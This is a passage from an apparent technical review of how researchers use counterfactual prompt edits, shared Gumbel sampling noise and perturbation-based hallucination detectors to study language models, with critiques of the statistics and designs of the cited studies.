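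Unblinding reduced the error in every model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1 per cent and more than 60 per cent. For gpt-4o-mini, the average error fell from 0.532 to 0.397. Both figures are poor, since a guess of 0.5 for every product and price can never be wrong by more than 0.5. Training the model further on the human survey helped far more. On product categories left out of that training, its error was 0.134 with blinded prompts throughout and 0.113 with unblinded ones.

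However, the unblinded prompt asks the model to be an expert predicting customers' behavior, while the blinded prompt asks it to be a customer. The unblinded prompt also mentions a survey and gives the range of prices, which alone would let the model judge whether $12 is cheap or expensive. By the standard that Yang and colleagues apply to gender edits, changing all of this at once is a compound treatment. A better test would keep the expert role, the survey and the price range in both prompts and vary only whether an experimenter or the shop chose the price.

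Unblinding also works better for forecasting human behaviour than for auditing a model. A hospital can't learn how its triage tool treats women by stating in the prompt that the patient's gender was randomly assigned, because no real patient's prompt will contain that statement. The statement might also signal to the model that it is being tested for bias, as an edit can in an agent run.

### Asking about facts that shouldn't move

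A researcher can also keep the prompt as it is and check whether the model's other assumptions have shifted. Lin and colleagues do this with negative control outcomes, an idea from epidemiology. These are outcomes the treatment can't affect, so a difference between the groups points to a bias.

In one experiment, Lin and colleagues had an AI agent discuss a book with a simulated reader specified only by age and sex. They instructed the agent to talk the book up in one condition and down in the other. Then, in separate branches of the conversation, they asked how likely the reader was to read the book and what the reader's race, citizenship and politics were. Discussing a book doesn't change anyone's race, so if the answers about race differ between conditions, the agent was talking to different simulated people in each.

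They measure the difference with the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(z | A = 1) − P(z | A = 0)|

where z runs over the possible answers. It is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. If 60 per cent of simulated readers report one party after praise and 70 per cent after criticism, and there are only two parties, the distance is 0.10.

Lin and colleagues found substantial distances in most of their experiments, including with recent models such as Gemma 4 31B. They suggest that models drift as a by-product of being good at inferring context. Their film experiment fits this explanation, since the two smallest and oldest models hardly drifted. But in their survey experiment, where the treatment was a leading statement before a political question, the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, drifted most, which doesn't fit.

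A distance is hard to interpret on its own because chance also produces one, as they acknowledge. With their 30 runs per condition, a trait split evenly between two values would give an average distance of about 0.10 even with no drift. With the 5 runs they used for Gemini 3 Flash, it would give about 0.25. Running the same condition twice and measuring the distance between the two batches would show how much distance chance alone produces.

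To reduce drift, they asked the simulated users for further facts, picked one set of answers at random, and wrote it into the persona for both conditions. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased drift for several models. Adding religion, and then answers to questions closely tied to the topic, reduced it. In the conversations, drift barely fell for GPT-OSS-20B. Some of the improvement elsewhere may be an artefact, because a fuller persona makes the answers more predictable and so shrinks the distance expected by chance too. For a trait split 95 to 5, 30 runs per condition give a distance of about 0.04 by chance, less than half the figure for an even split.

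The estimated treatment effects also changed as the facts were added, then levelled off. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that drift had biased the original estimates. Focalism could also explain the change, since the added questions were about the topic of the experiment.

When the edit changes a person's gender, occupation can't serve as a negative control, because gender affects which jobs people hold. If the model assumes a different job for the female patient, whether that is an error depends on which effect the researcher wants to estimate.

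### Edits written by people and by models

Changing a price requires only replacing one number, but changing whether a restaurant review praises the food means rewriting sentences, and the person or model rewriting them may also change other details.

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers edit 2,299 real reviews. The workers changed the verdict on the food, service, ambiance or noise and tried to keep everything else the same. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled all four aspects of every text, so the labels show both whether an edit made the intended change and whether it altered the other three aspects. The majority label for the edited aspect matched the goal in 99 per cent of cases.

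However, nobody labelled formality or tone, and the edits were often large. Their sizes clustered around 0.28 and 0.77 on a scale where 0 means no change. All the earlier concerns about wording apply to edits this large.

Abraham and colleagues used the pairs to measure how much a concept affects a classifier's predictions. When a review's verdict on the service changed from negative to positive, a BERT model trained to predict star ratings raised its prediction by 1.42 stars on average, while the human ratings rose by only 0.98. For food, the model's prediction rose by 1.90 and the human ratings by 1.84. They then tested how well explanation methods could predict these effects without seeing the edited texts. A very simple form of matching did best overall. It finds another real review that has the desired labels and compares the classifier's outputs on the two reviews.

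Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, compared matching with edits written by a language model, and set out what an edit should hold fixed. Suppose a researcher wants to measure the effect of education on a hiring model, and an applicant's age affects both their education and their work experience. Age is a confounder, so it should stay fixed. If education also affects work experience, then experience is a mediator. It should change with education if the researcher wants the total effect, and stay fixed if they want only the direct effect.

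On the restaurant reviews, the model-written edits predicted the effects better than matching, although matching was up to 1,000 times faster. Gat and colleagues also prove that approximate counterfactuals always rank the effects of concepts in the right order if the approximate texts produce, on average, the same prediction as the true intervention. A language model's rewrites may not meet that condition.

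### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address a problem with using rewrites to study reward models, which developers use to score a chatbot's responses and train it. To test whether a reward model favours, say, positive sentiment, they ask GPT-4o to reverse a response's sentiment and change nothing else. But GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos too, so comparing the original with the rewrite mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of correcting typos.

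Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite, restoring the original attribute, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Write R(y) for the reward of response y, and Re(y, w) for a rewrite of y that gives the attribute the value w, either 1 or 0. For a response that has the attribute,

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for a response that lacks it,

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

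The estimated effect is the average of δ over all responses. Both texts in each comparison are GPT-4o outputs, so both have clean spelling.

To test this, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typing errors to the reviews that start with one. Below are the results for two of their examples, the first of which has errors in 30 per cent of its words.

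| | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has errors | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no errors | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Average | | | | −1.0 | −0.05 |

A researcher who used one rewrite would conclude that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that open with a vowel. Over the full set of reviews, the estimate from one rewrite moved further from zero as Reber and colleagues added more errors, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

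The method assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes follow the same distribution in both directions. Suppose GPT-4o adds politeness worth 0.3 points of reward whenever it makes a review positive, and removes it whenever it makes one negative. The changes in politeness then don't cancel, and the estimated effect of sentiment is 0.3 points too high. The proof also assumes that the effect of the unintended changes on reward doesn't depend on the attribute being changed. If spelling errors lower the reward for positive reviews more than for negative ones, the method estimates the effect of sentiment in correctly spelled text, which may differ from its effect in the original reviews.

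Rewriting twice corrects for what the rewriter changes in the text, but not for what the model under study infers from it. Even if a rewriter turned "$8" into "$12" and back without altering another character, the model simulating the customer would still infer a different shop at each price.

### Texts generated from a known causal model

When people edit a text to change one fact, they have to guess what else would change, and they may guess wrong. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *LIBERTy* by inventing the world that the texts describe. They built three datasets: interviews with nurses, medical forum posts and job applicants' personal statements.

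1. Write an equation for each concept, giving its value in terms of its causes and a random noise term.
2. Draw values for everything, and have GPT-4o, at temperature 0, write a text that expresses them. A randomly chosen persona and template keep the texts varied.
3. To make a counterfactual, change one concept, keep every noise term along with the persona and template, recompute whatever depends on the changed concept, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

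In the nurse dataset, the equation for a nurse's hospital department is 0.5G + 0.4R + 0.4 + ε, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. G is 1 for men and 0 for women, R is a code for race, and ε is the noise. A male nurse with R = 0 and ε = 0.7 has a total of 1.6, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. Changing his gender to female while keeping R and ε fixed lowers the total to 1.1, which rounds to 1, intensive care. Toker and colleagues print a pair with this change, in which a male psychiatric nurse called James becomes a female nurse in intensive care.

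The printed pair also shows that a known causal model doesn't remove wording effects. The interviewer greets James by name, but the female nurse is unnamed. A model that predicts workplace violence might respond to the gender, the department or the missing name.

On this benchmark, matching outperformed model-written edits, the reverse of what Gat and colleagues had found. Averaged over five models and three datasets, the best matching method had an error of 0.34 and ordered pairs of effects correctly 74 per cent of the time. Model-written edits had an error of 0.55 and ordered pairs correctly 49 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Toker and colleagues explain that a language model scores well on the restaurant benchmark by editing as people do, whereas on theirs it scores well by following the equations.

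This result needs careful interpretation because the rewriting model was not given those equations. It could not infer that a female James would work in intensive care, while matching chose from texts that the same equations had produced. The matching method also relied on a DeBERTa model trained on the same prediction task. The method's error was 0.16 when the model being explained was also a DeBERTa, but 0.48 when it was GPT-4o. If a researcher wants the direct effect of gender, with the job held fixed, it is correct for the rewrite to leave James in the psychiatric department.

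Toker and colleagues tested four instructions for the rewriter on the job applications. The instruction to hold every other concept fixed gave a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and a better ordering (0.58 against 0.54) than the instruction to hold confounders fixed and let mediators vary. Yet they describe the second instruction as the best, and causal theory also recommends it for estimating a total effect. With either instruction, the rewriter did much worse than the best matching method.

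They also report that models without training on the invented data, such as GPT-4o, respond less to race, gender and age, and they attribute this to the developers' efforts to reduce bias. That explanation is doubtful. We wouldn't expect a model that never saw the data to have learned its invented links between race and outcome. GPT-4o also had the largest response to race of the five models in the nurse interviews, with a score of 0.72. The score adds up the absolute changes in a model's predictions, so changes caused by rewording also increase it.

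### Edits found by search

All these studies choose the concept first and then measure its effect. Another approach, long used to explain the decisions of simpler predictive systems, searches for an edit that changes the output. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) adapts it to models that generate text by looking for a minimal change to the prompt that would alter some property of the output. The paper notes that run-to-run variation in the outputs complicates this.

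Variation between runs can seriously mislead a researcher who searches many edits for one that changes the answer. Suppose a model answers "visit a clinic" half the time, and a researcher tries 200 edits, none of which has any effect, with 20 runs each. The most successful edit will typically produce that answer in about 16 of its 20 runs, an apparent effect of 30 percentage points that is due entirely to chance. Running the chosen edit again and counting only the new runs removes this error.

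A claim about a concept has to be tested on new prompts, not just on new runs of the same prompt. An edit can have a large and repeatable effect on one prompt because of something peculiar to that prompt, and a search for large effects will favour such edits. It will also favour edits that imply many other facts, since these can change an answer in more ways. If the search finds that "female" makes a clinic visit a more likely answer for one patient with stomach pain, the effect may come from the possibility of pregnancy. To learn whether gender matters more generally, the researcher should fix the edit and the predicted direction of its effect in advance, then test them on a few hundred patient descriptions that the search never used. These should include complaints such as a sprained wrist, where pregnancy is unlikely to have much bearing on the answer.

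## What would this same output have been under another prompt?

Testing an edit on a few hundred patient descriptions gives an average effect, which a hospital needs when deciding whether to use a triage tool. But suppose the model told a man with stomach pain to wait at home, and he wants to know whether it would have sent him to a clinic if his prompt had contained "female" instead of "male". In the invented figures for this case, the edit raises the probability of "visit a clinic" from 0.62 to 0.66. Those figures describe many runs, but he is asking about one run that has already ended.

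Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, point out that these questions belong to different levels of Judea Pearl's account of causation. The average effect is a comparison of two interventions. The patient's question is a counterfactual in the strict sense, because it is about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. Most studies that use counterfactual prompts therefore measure the effects of interventions, despite the name. One way to answer the patient is to reuse the random numbers from his run.

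### Keeping the random numbers

A model's probabilities determine how often the program should pick each token, but many procedures pick tokens at those rates. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) uses Gumbel-max sampling, which produces each token in three steps.

1. Run the network to get the probability p(k) of every token k in the vocabulary, and take its natural logarithm.
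2. For each token, draw a number U between 0 and 1 at random and compute the noise G(k) = −ln(−ln U). Numbers computed this way follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
3. Add the two, and output the token with the highest total ln p(k) + G(k).

This picks each token with exactly its probability. The token with the highest total is the one with the shortest random waiting time, where token k's waiting time is (−ln U)/p(k). Doubling a token's probability halves its average waiting time, and the chance that token k has the shortest waiting time is p(k).

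Once the noise is fixed, the output is no longer random. To generate a counterfactual output, Chatzi and colleagues change the prompt or an earlier token, run the network again, and add the same noise at the same positions. Storing the noise would take one number per vocabulary token at every position, so they store the state of the random number generator and recompute the noise from it. Reusing a random seed has the same effect if both runs start at the first output token. If the second run starts partway through the output, each position gets the noise from a different position in the first run.

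Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise for text when it wasn't saved. At each position, they draw the highest total at random and assign it to the token that appears in the text. They then draw a total for every other token, each below the highest, and subtract ln p(k) from each total to recover the noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so this gives a distribution of possible counterfactuals rather than one.

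### An edit that changes one answer in ten

Suppose a model can output only A or B, and the probability of A is 0.6 under the original prompt and 0.5 under the edited one. The noise is 0.20 for A and 0.40 for B under both prompts. Under the original prompt, the log probabilities plus noise are −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 for A and −0.92 + 0.40 = −0.52 for B, so the output is A. Under the edited prompt, they are −0.49 for A and −0.29 for B, so the output is B.

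Most noise draws give the same output under both prompts. The program outputs A when the noise for B minus the noise for A is less than ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of A. This limit is 0.405 under the original prompt and 0 under the edited one, so the edit changes the output only when the difference is between 0 and 0.405, which happens 10 per cent of the time.

| | A → B | B → A | Outputs differ | Fall in A |
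|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 30% | 20% | 50% | 10 points |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10 points |

The average effect is the same in both rows, but the flip rate is five times higher in the first. So a flip rate computed from sampled outputs depends on the model, the edit, and how the researcher handled the random numbers.

For the man with stomach pain, 38 of every 100 runs of the original prompt end in "wait at home". If we repeat those 38 runs with the edited prompt and the same Gumbel noise, four change to "visit a clinic". The chance that the edit would have changed his "wait at home" answer is therefore 4/38, or about 11 per cent.

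### Stories, census records and the Louvre

Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct for a short story about a captain, with a happy or a sad ending. The model wrote about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and loses everyone she loves. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue. The story changed within a few words when the model used fresh sampling noise. When it reused the original noise, the story stayed the same for a whole sentence and the start of the next, then went on to reunite Maeve with her lost love. The name changed the story for this draw of noise, but another draw might have reversed the two endings, so the example doesn't show that captains called Maeve generally get happier endings.

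They also ran a larger test on answers to 2,000 questions that people had asked chatbots. They replaced one token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half. Each time, the model regenerated everything after the replaced token. For both Llama and Mistral's Ministral 8B, the new text was closer to the original when they reused the original noise than when they drew fresh noise.

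In a third experiment, Chatzi and colleagues looked for bias. They had the models write census records for fictional people, which gave 114 usable records from Llama and 158 from Ministral. They then changed each person's sex or race and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. In Llama's original records, men and women had the same median income. But when their sex was changed, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. In Ministral's records, changing people's race from Asian American to Black shifted their jobs from science and engineering towards the humanities.

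The edit matters more here than the shared noise, because fresh noise would give the same average changes over enough runs. Each record lists citizenship, race, marital status and occupation after sex and before income, so changing a person's sex can also lead the model to give that person a different race. Chatzi and colleagues therefore also measured a direct effect on income with those entries held fixed. That effect had the same direction but varied less. They report no comparison with a neutral edit, so wording may account for some of the changes.

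Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt, and asked what the changed model would have written in place of a given text. They used MEMIT, a technique for editing facts stored in a model's weights, to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They generated counterfactual versions of 500 continuations of arbitrary Wikipedia sentences. The edit should not have affected these continuations, but the new versions typically differed from the originals by 10 to 15 per cent. Other techniques, such as instruction tuning, caused larger changes.

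They also took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. Only 54.6 per cent of the counterfactual versions placed it in Rome. This may understate how well the edit worked, because selecting sentences that contain "Paris" tends to make the inferred noise for "Paris" high, and the edited model reuses that noise.

### The same probabilities, different counterfactuals

The figure of 11 per cent depends on the sampling procedure. The two probabilities imply only that the man's chance of a different answer is between 11 and 100 per cent. At least 4 of the 38 "wait" runs must switch to "visit", because the number of "visit" runs rises by 4. All 38 could switch if 34 of the "visit" runs switched to "wait".

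Gumbel-max sampling gives the lowest value in that range because it has a property called counterfactual stability. The output can change to another token only if the edit multiplies that token's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. This property determines the answer when there are two possible tokens, but not when there are three.

Suppose the model can answer "home", "clinic" or "hospital", and the edited prompt adds that the clinic is closed. The probabilities below come from an abstract example in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025).

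| | Home | Clinic | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Edited prompt | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

The original answer was "clinic". Suppose the program uses another standard procedure, inverse transform sampling. It draws one number U between 0 and 1, goes down a list of the answers adding up their probabilities, and stops at the first answer that takes the sum above U. It uses the same U for the original and edited prompts.

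- If the list runs clinic, home, hospital, an original answer of "clinic" means that U was below 0.4. Under the edited prompt, every U below 0.4 gives "home". The answer would certainly have been "home".
- If the list runs home, clinic, hospital, "clinic" means that U was between 0.3 and 0.7. Under the edited prompt, U gives "home" below 0.4 and "hospital" above it. The answer would have been "home" with probability 0.25 and "hospital" with probability 0.75.

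Both lists reproduce the probabilities in the table exactly, so no number of independent runs could show which one the program uses. Both also satisfy counterfactual stability in this example. Gumbel-max sampling gives a third answer, 0.35 for "home" and 0.65 for "hospital". Lally and colleagues show that without further assumptions, the probability of "home" could be anything from 0 to 1.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and defend their choice of Gumbel noise with a theorem. If each token's total is a fixed score plus noise drawn independently from the same distribution, then with more than two tokens only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities. But the theorem supports their choice only if we accept that sampling works this way, an assumption they justify mainly by its long use in theories of human choice.

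### Should the original output matter at all?

Beckers objects that the Gumbel method fits neither the literal nor the intended interpretation of a language model. On the literal interpretation, the model runs on a deterministic computer, and its "random" numbers may depend on something like the time of day. The answer to the patient's counterfactual could then depend on the day of his run, which isn't what he wants to know about. On the intended interpretation, the program picks each token at random with the model's probabilities, and there is no hidden noise to preserve. The Gumbel method preserves noise, as the literal interpretation would, but it also assumes that a researcher can replace the sampler without changing the model.

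Beckers's alternative is to run the edited prompt again. If the prompt x produced the output y, the probability that x′ would have produced y′ is

P*(y′ | x, y, x′) = P(y′ | x′)

so y makes no difference. In his nondeterministic causal models, an observed run is evidence only about what follows from the causes that were present in it. The whole prompt is among the causes of every output token. Once the prompt changes, no token has the same causes as before, and the original run provides no information about what would have followed. This method needs no access to the sampler, so it works with any model that a researcher can prompt.

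Beckers's method gives a 66 per cent chance that the man told to wait at home would have been told to "visit a clinic" under the other prompt, compared with 11 per cent using shared Gumbel noise. Both methods give the same average effect of four points.

In the three-answer example, a rerun gives 0.4 for "home" and 0.6 for "hospital", while the Gumbel method gives 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers argues that nothing in the observed run could justify this shift. Within the Gumbel model, the reason for it is that "clinic" had the highest total, so the noise for the other two answers was probably not very high. That lowers the chance of "home" more, because "home" is less likely than "hospital" under the edited prompt and depends more on high noise to win. But this assumes that each answer has its own noise, which Beckers rejects. Lally and colleagues also arrive at 0.4 and 0.6, by assuming that if an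 outcome was possible in the original run and didn't happen, that can't make it more likely.

Neither group seems to have replied in print. However, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), several of whom are Chatzi's co-authors, note in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that the default sampler in PyTorch, a software library that many language models run on, already implements Gumbel-max sampling. A researcher who uses it can save the noise without replacing anything. This weakens the charge that the method changes the model, but the counterfactual still depends on a random state that has nothing to do with the patient.

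Beckers accepts that counterfactual stability suits some purposes, though not a search for small edits that change the answer. He proposes imposing it without noise by excluding the outputs that stability rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In the two-token example, an original A would then stay A or become B with equal probability, and an original B would always stay B. Over many runs, A would appear 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent of the time, although its probability under the edited prompt is 50 per cent. Averaging these counterfactuals would therefore give an effect of 0.3, instead of the correct 0.1 that plain reruns and shared Gumbel noise both give.

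A researcher can safely tell the patient that the other prompt would have given him a 66 per cent chance of "visit a clinic". The stronger claim, that this run would probably have ended in "wait at home" anyway, holds only if the program samples in a particular way.

### Fewer samples for the same average

Shared noise is useful even if we reject the single-output counterfactual, because it can make an average effect cheaper to estimate. Let R and R′ be the scores of two outputs, such as 1 for "visit a clinic" and 0 otherwise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues use the identity

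Var(R − R′) with independent noise = Var(R − R′) with shared noise + 2 Cov(R, R′)

where the covariance is the one under shared noise. If the same noise tends to raise or lower both scores together, sharing it reduces the variance. In the two-token example, the variance falls from 0.49 to 0.09.

In the stomach-pain example, independent sampling needed about 1,100 outputs per prompt to distinguish the four-point effect from zero. With shared noise, 4 per cent of pairs differ, all in the same direction. Six differing pairs give a two-sided p-value of 0.031, and finding six requires sampling about 150 pairs on average.

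Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the method by comparing models rather than prompts. On multiple-choice computer science questions, sharing noise between two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters reduced the samples needed for an equally accurate comparison by 40 per cent. The saving reached 75 per cent for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones. Savings for prompt edits should likewise be largest when the edit barely changes the model's probabilities.

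Sharing noise provably reduces the variance when the answer is one of two single tokens. It is more useful for longer outputs, where a researcher can't calculate the difference directly from the token probabilities. Reported results on maths word problems and programming tasks are similar.

When a study counts how often one model's output beats another's, shared noise can change the result itself. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers to 500 questions. Llama 3.1 8B tied for first with a compressed version of itself under independent noise, but ranked first alone under shared noise. They suggest randomness may confound the usual rankings. But a win rate depends on which outputs the researcher pairs, as the patient's counterfactual does, so the models' probabilities alone don't determine which ranking is correct.

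Shared noise does not remove the effects of wording, so it cannot correct for a badly chosen edit. It only narrows the confidence interval, which may make the evidence about gender look stronger.

### When the two outputs diverge

Two outputs sampled with the same noise keep matching only while the model gives similar probabilities to the next token under both prompts. If matching outputs have a 1 per cent chance of diverging at each token, about 37 per cent of pairs still match after 100 tokens, and fewer than 1 per cent after 500.

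From then on, the noise at each position is still the same, but it applies to unrelated choices. Suppose the 60th token of Lyra's story is "gold", partly because the noise for "gold" was high at that position. The 60th token of Maeve's story may fall in a sentence about a kiss, where "gold" has almost no chance whatever its noise. A likely token there, such as "tender", was probably very unlikely at position 60 of Lyra's story, so its absence there is almost no evidence about its noise, which is effectively a new random draw. Even if Maeve's story repeated one of Lyra's sentences starting one token later, each token would get the noise that applied to the next token in Lyra's story.

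*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) proves an extreme version of this for a simpler kind of system, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the real and imagined runs have no possible next states in common, the Gumbel counterfactual has exactly the same distribution as a fresh run. A language model usually gives every token some probability, so this condition seldom holds exactly unless the sampler excludes unlikely tokens. It holds approximately whenever the likely next tokens in the two texts differ.

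The Gumbel method and Beckers's method therefore differ most on the opening of a long output and hardly at all on what comes after the texts diverge. A researcher who wants to know whether a captain's name affects her chance of a happy ending has to generate many stories with each name, and shared noise will probably reduce that number only slightly.

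## What does hallucination detection show about causal validity?

Researchers also perturb text to detect hallucinations, which are outputs that are false, or unsupported by their source, but presented as fact. Several detection methods change an answer, or add something to it, and treat the size of the model's reaction as a sign of whether the answer is a hallucination. Some developers describe these methods in causal terms, but a high detection score doesn't confirm that description. A detector needs only a signal that differs between true and false answers, and that signal may have nothing to do with why the model gave a false one.

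*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of 30 studies, distinguishes research on the causes of hallucinations from research on detecting them. It classifies a study under "cause" if the study explains what produces hallucinations, under "detection" if it identifies them after they occur, and under both if it does both.

### A good detector with no causal effect

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half about obscure people and half about famous people. It gets 90 per cent of the obscure group wrong and 10 per cent of the famous group. It also writes long answers to 90 per cent of the obscure group and 10 per cent of the famous group. Within each group, long and short answers are equally likely to be wrong. A detector that flags every long answer gets these results.

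| | False answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Long (flagged) | 410 | 90 |
| Short (not flagged) | 90 | 410 |

Precision (the share of flagged answers that are false) and recall (the share of false answers that the detector flags) are both 82 per cent, so the F1 score, their harmonic mean, is 0.82.

Now suppose the developer instructs the model to keep every answer short, and the instruction changes nothing else. The model still gives 500 false answers, but the detector finds none of them. Length has no effect on accuracy in this example. The person's obscurity causes both the length and the errors.

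A real cause of false answers can also be a poor way to detect them. Suppose a misprinted date in one source always leads the model to a false answer, but only 5 of the 1,000 questions draw on that source. A detector that looks for the misprint will find only 5 of the 500 false answers.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that false answers tend to be longer, and that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors. Length may cause some errors, since a longer answer has more room for mistakes, but we can't determine the size of that effect from detection scores.

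A detector can also fail when the reason for the errors changes. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) grouped factual questions by how often the names in the question and the answer occur together. When this association was stronger, the model gave wrong answers more confidently and repeated them more consistently over ten runs. Every detector tested also did worse, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest associations.

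### Altering a claim and asking again

*Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Feng, 2025) presents a four-step method that starts from statements a model has already made.

1. Split the model's response into separate factual statements.
2. Generate four altered versions of each statement. A factual probe changes a name or relationship ("Einstein developed the theory of relativity" becomes "Newton developed the theory of relativity"). Other probes change a date, change a number, or reverse cause and effect ("Wet streets cause rain").
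3. Ask the model how confident it is in the original and in each altered version.
4. Combine the differences in confidence with the variance of the confidence scores, and flag the statement if the result passes a threshold.

The main quantity is

Sensitivity(s) = (1/k) Σ |Conf(s) − Conf(cᵢ)|

where s is the original statement, c₁ to cₖ are the altered versions, and Conf is the model's stated confidence. A model that knows who developed relativity should be confident about Einstein and doubtful about Newton, which gives a high score. A low score suggests that the model can't tell the original from the alternatives.

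This method measures how changing a statement affects the confidence the model later expresses in it. That is a string-level effect on a new output in a new prompt. The method never edits the user's question, which led to the original statement, so it can't show why the model made that statement.

Taking the absolute value of the difference in confidence also hides which version the model favors. One of Feng's examples of a hallucination is "The Berlin Wall fell in 1988". An altered version could give the year as 1989, which is correct. If the model's confidence is 0.1 for 1988 and 0.9 for 1989, the absolute difference is 0.8. A true statement at 0.9 and a false alternative at 0.1 would give the same result. Keeping the sign would separate the two cases. This may be why Feng's four examples of flagged statements have high sensitivities, from 0.64 to 0.72, even though the method treats low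 sensitivity as an indication of hallucination.

Feng tested the method on 100 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on 200 factual statements and 50 known hallucinations from GPT-4. Its F1 score on TruthfulQA was 0.816. Asking the model for its confidence scored 0.721, and checking external sources scored 0.752. Two methods that compare several sampled answers, SelfCheckGPT and self-consistency, scored 0.774 and 0.786. Leaving out the factual probes lowered the method's score by 0.042, while leaving out any other type of probe lowered it by 0.012 to 0.018.

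The ranking is doubtful for two reasons. Feng chose the thresholds to maximise F1 on TruthfulQA, so the score there is probably optimistic. The results are also inconsistent. The share of test statements that were false can be calculated from accuracy, precision and recall, and it comes to 48 to 49 per cent for each of the four baselines but 42 per cent for counterfactual probing. Either the methods were tested on different statements or at least one figure is wrong.

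The ablation, which removes one type of probe at a time, shows which probes help detection, but not that the model is reacting to the changed fact. Showing that would require a paraphrase baseline, such as "Einstein formulated the theory of relativity". If the model's confidence moved as much after that edit, the sensitivity score would be measuring the model's response to wording.

Feng also softens flagged statements with words such as "reportedly" and reports that their average hallucination score falls from 0.734 to 0.489. But that score comes from the detector, so the drop doesn't show that the statements became more accurate.

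### Adding a sentence and reading the middle layers

*Mycelium* (2026), an overview of hallucination detectors, separates methods that use only text from methods that read a model's internal state. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer takes a set of numbers for every token and turns it into a new set. These numbers are the model's activations. Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Shaking to Reveal*, measure how much the activations in a middle layer change when an extra sentence follows the answer. They expect true answers to produce larger changes than false ones.

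1. Give the model a question, its answer, and a request to say whether the answer is true. Record the activations at the final token.
2. Have the model write a short sentence that changes the style of the answer but not its meaning, and insert it after the answer.
3. Adjust the numbers that represent this sentence, using a small trained network that reads the question and answer.
4. Run the model again and record the activations at the final token.
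5. Pass both sets of activations through a second trained network, called the encoder, and compute 1 − cos(z, z̃), where z and z̃ are its outputs for the two runs.

The cosine is 1 when z and z̃ point in the same direction, so a larger result means a larger change. Luo and colleagues trained both small networks on 100 labelled answers, aiming for a cosine below 0.3 for true answers and above 0.7 for false ones. To evaluate the detector, they counted an answer as true if DeepSeek-V3, another language model, scored its similarity to a reference answer above 0.5.

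AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random true answer and a random false answer in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over four question-answering datasets, the method's AUROC was 0.754 on Llama 3 8B and 0.727 on Qwen2.5 7B, ahead of all 12 baselines. The best baseline on Llama was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations without perturbing them.

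| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.754 |
| Full method without the model-written starting sentence | 0.750 |
| Linear probe, no perturbation | 0.717 |
| One learned perturbation for all answers | 0.716 |
| One fixed sentence for all answers | 0.709 |
| Full method without the encoder | 0.658 |

Adding the same sentence to every answer did no better than using the linear probe alone. The advantage comes from tailoring the added sentence to each answer, which makes the result harder to interpret causally. The network that adjusts the sentence takes the question and answer as input and is trained with the true and false labels, so it can learn to make a bigger adjustment whenever an answer looks true. A drug trial would have the same problem if doctors gave larger doses to healthier patients. The numbers that represent the adjusted sentence also may not correspond to any sentence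 a person could type.

To test whether true answers shift more, Luo and colleagues tried to reverse the training goal. The mean AUROC fell to 0.676, which they take as support for the original direction. But they only swapped the two thresholds, which weakened the original goal without reversing it. Under their formulas, training still pushes the cosine down for true answers, now until it is below 0.7, and up for false answers, now until it is above 0.3. A cosine of 0.5 for every answer would satisfy both goals. They could have reversed the training by swapping the labels.

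The method has practical advantages over a linear probe. After training on TriviaQA, it scored 0.739 on TydiQA-GP, compared with 0.671 for the probe. Its lead within a dataset shrinks with more training data, however. On TruthfulQA, it beat the probe by 0.734 to 0.687 with 100 labelled answers, but only by 0.772 to 0.767 with 512.

The fixed sentence and the linear probe are useful controls. Luo and colleagues don't report checking that the added sentences preserved meaning, or comparing them with additions of equal length that changed it. Without these checks, we can't say which property of the added sentences changed the activations.

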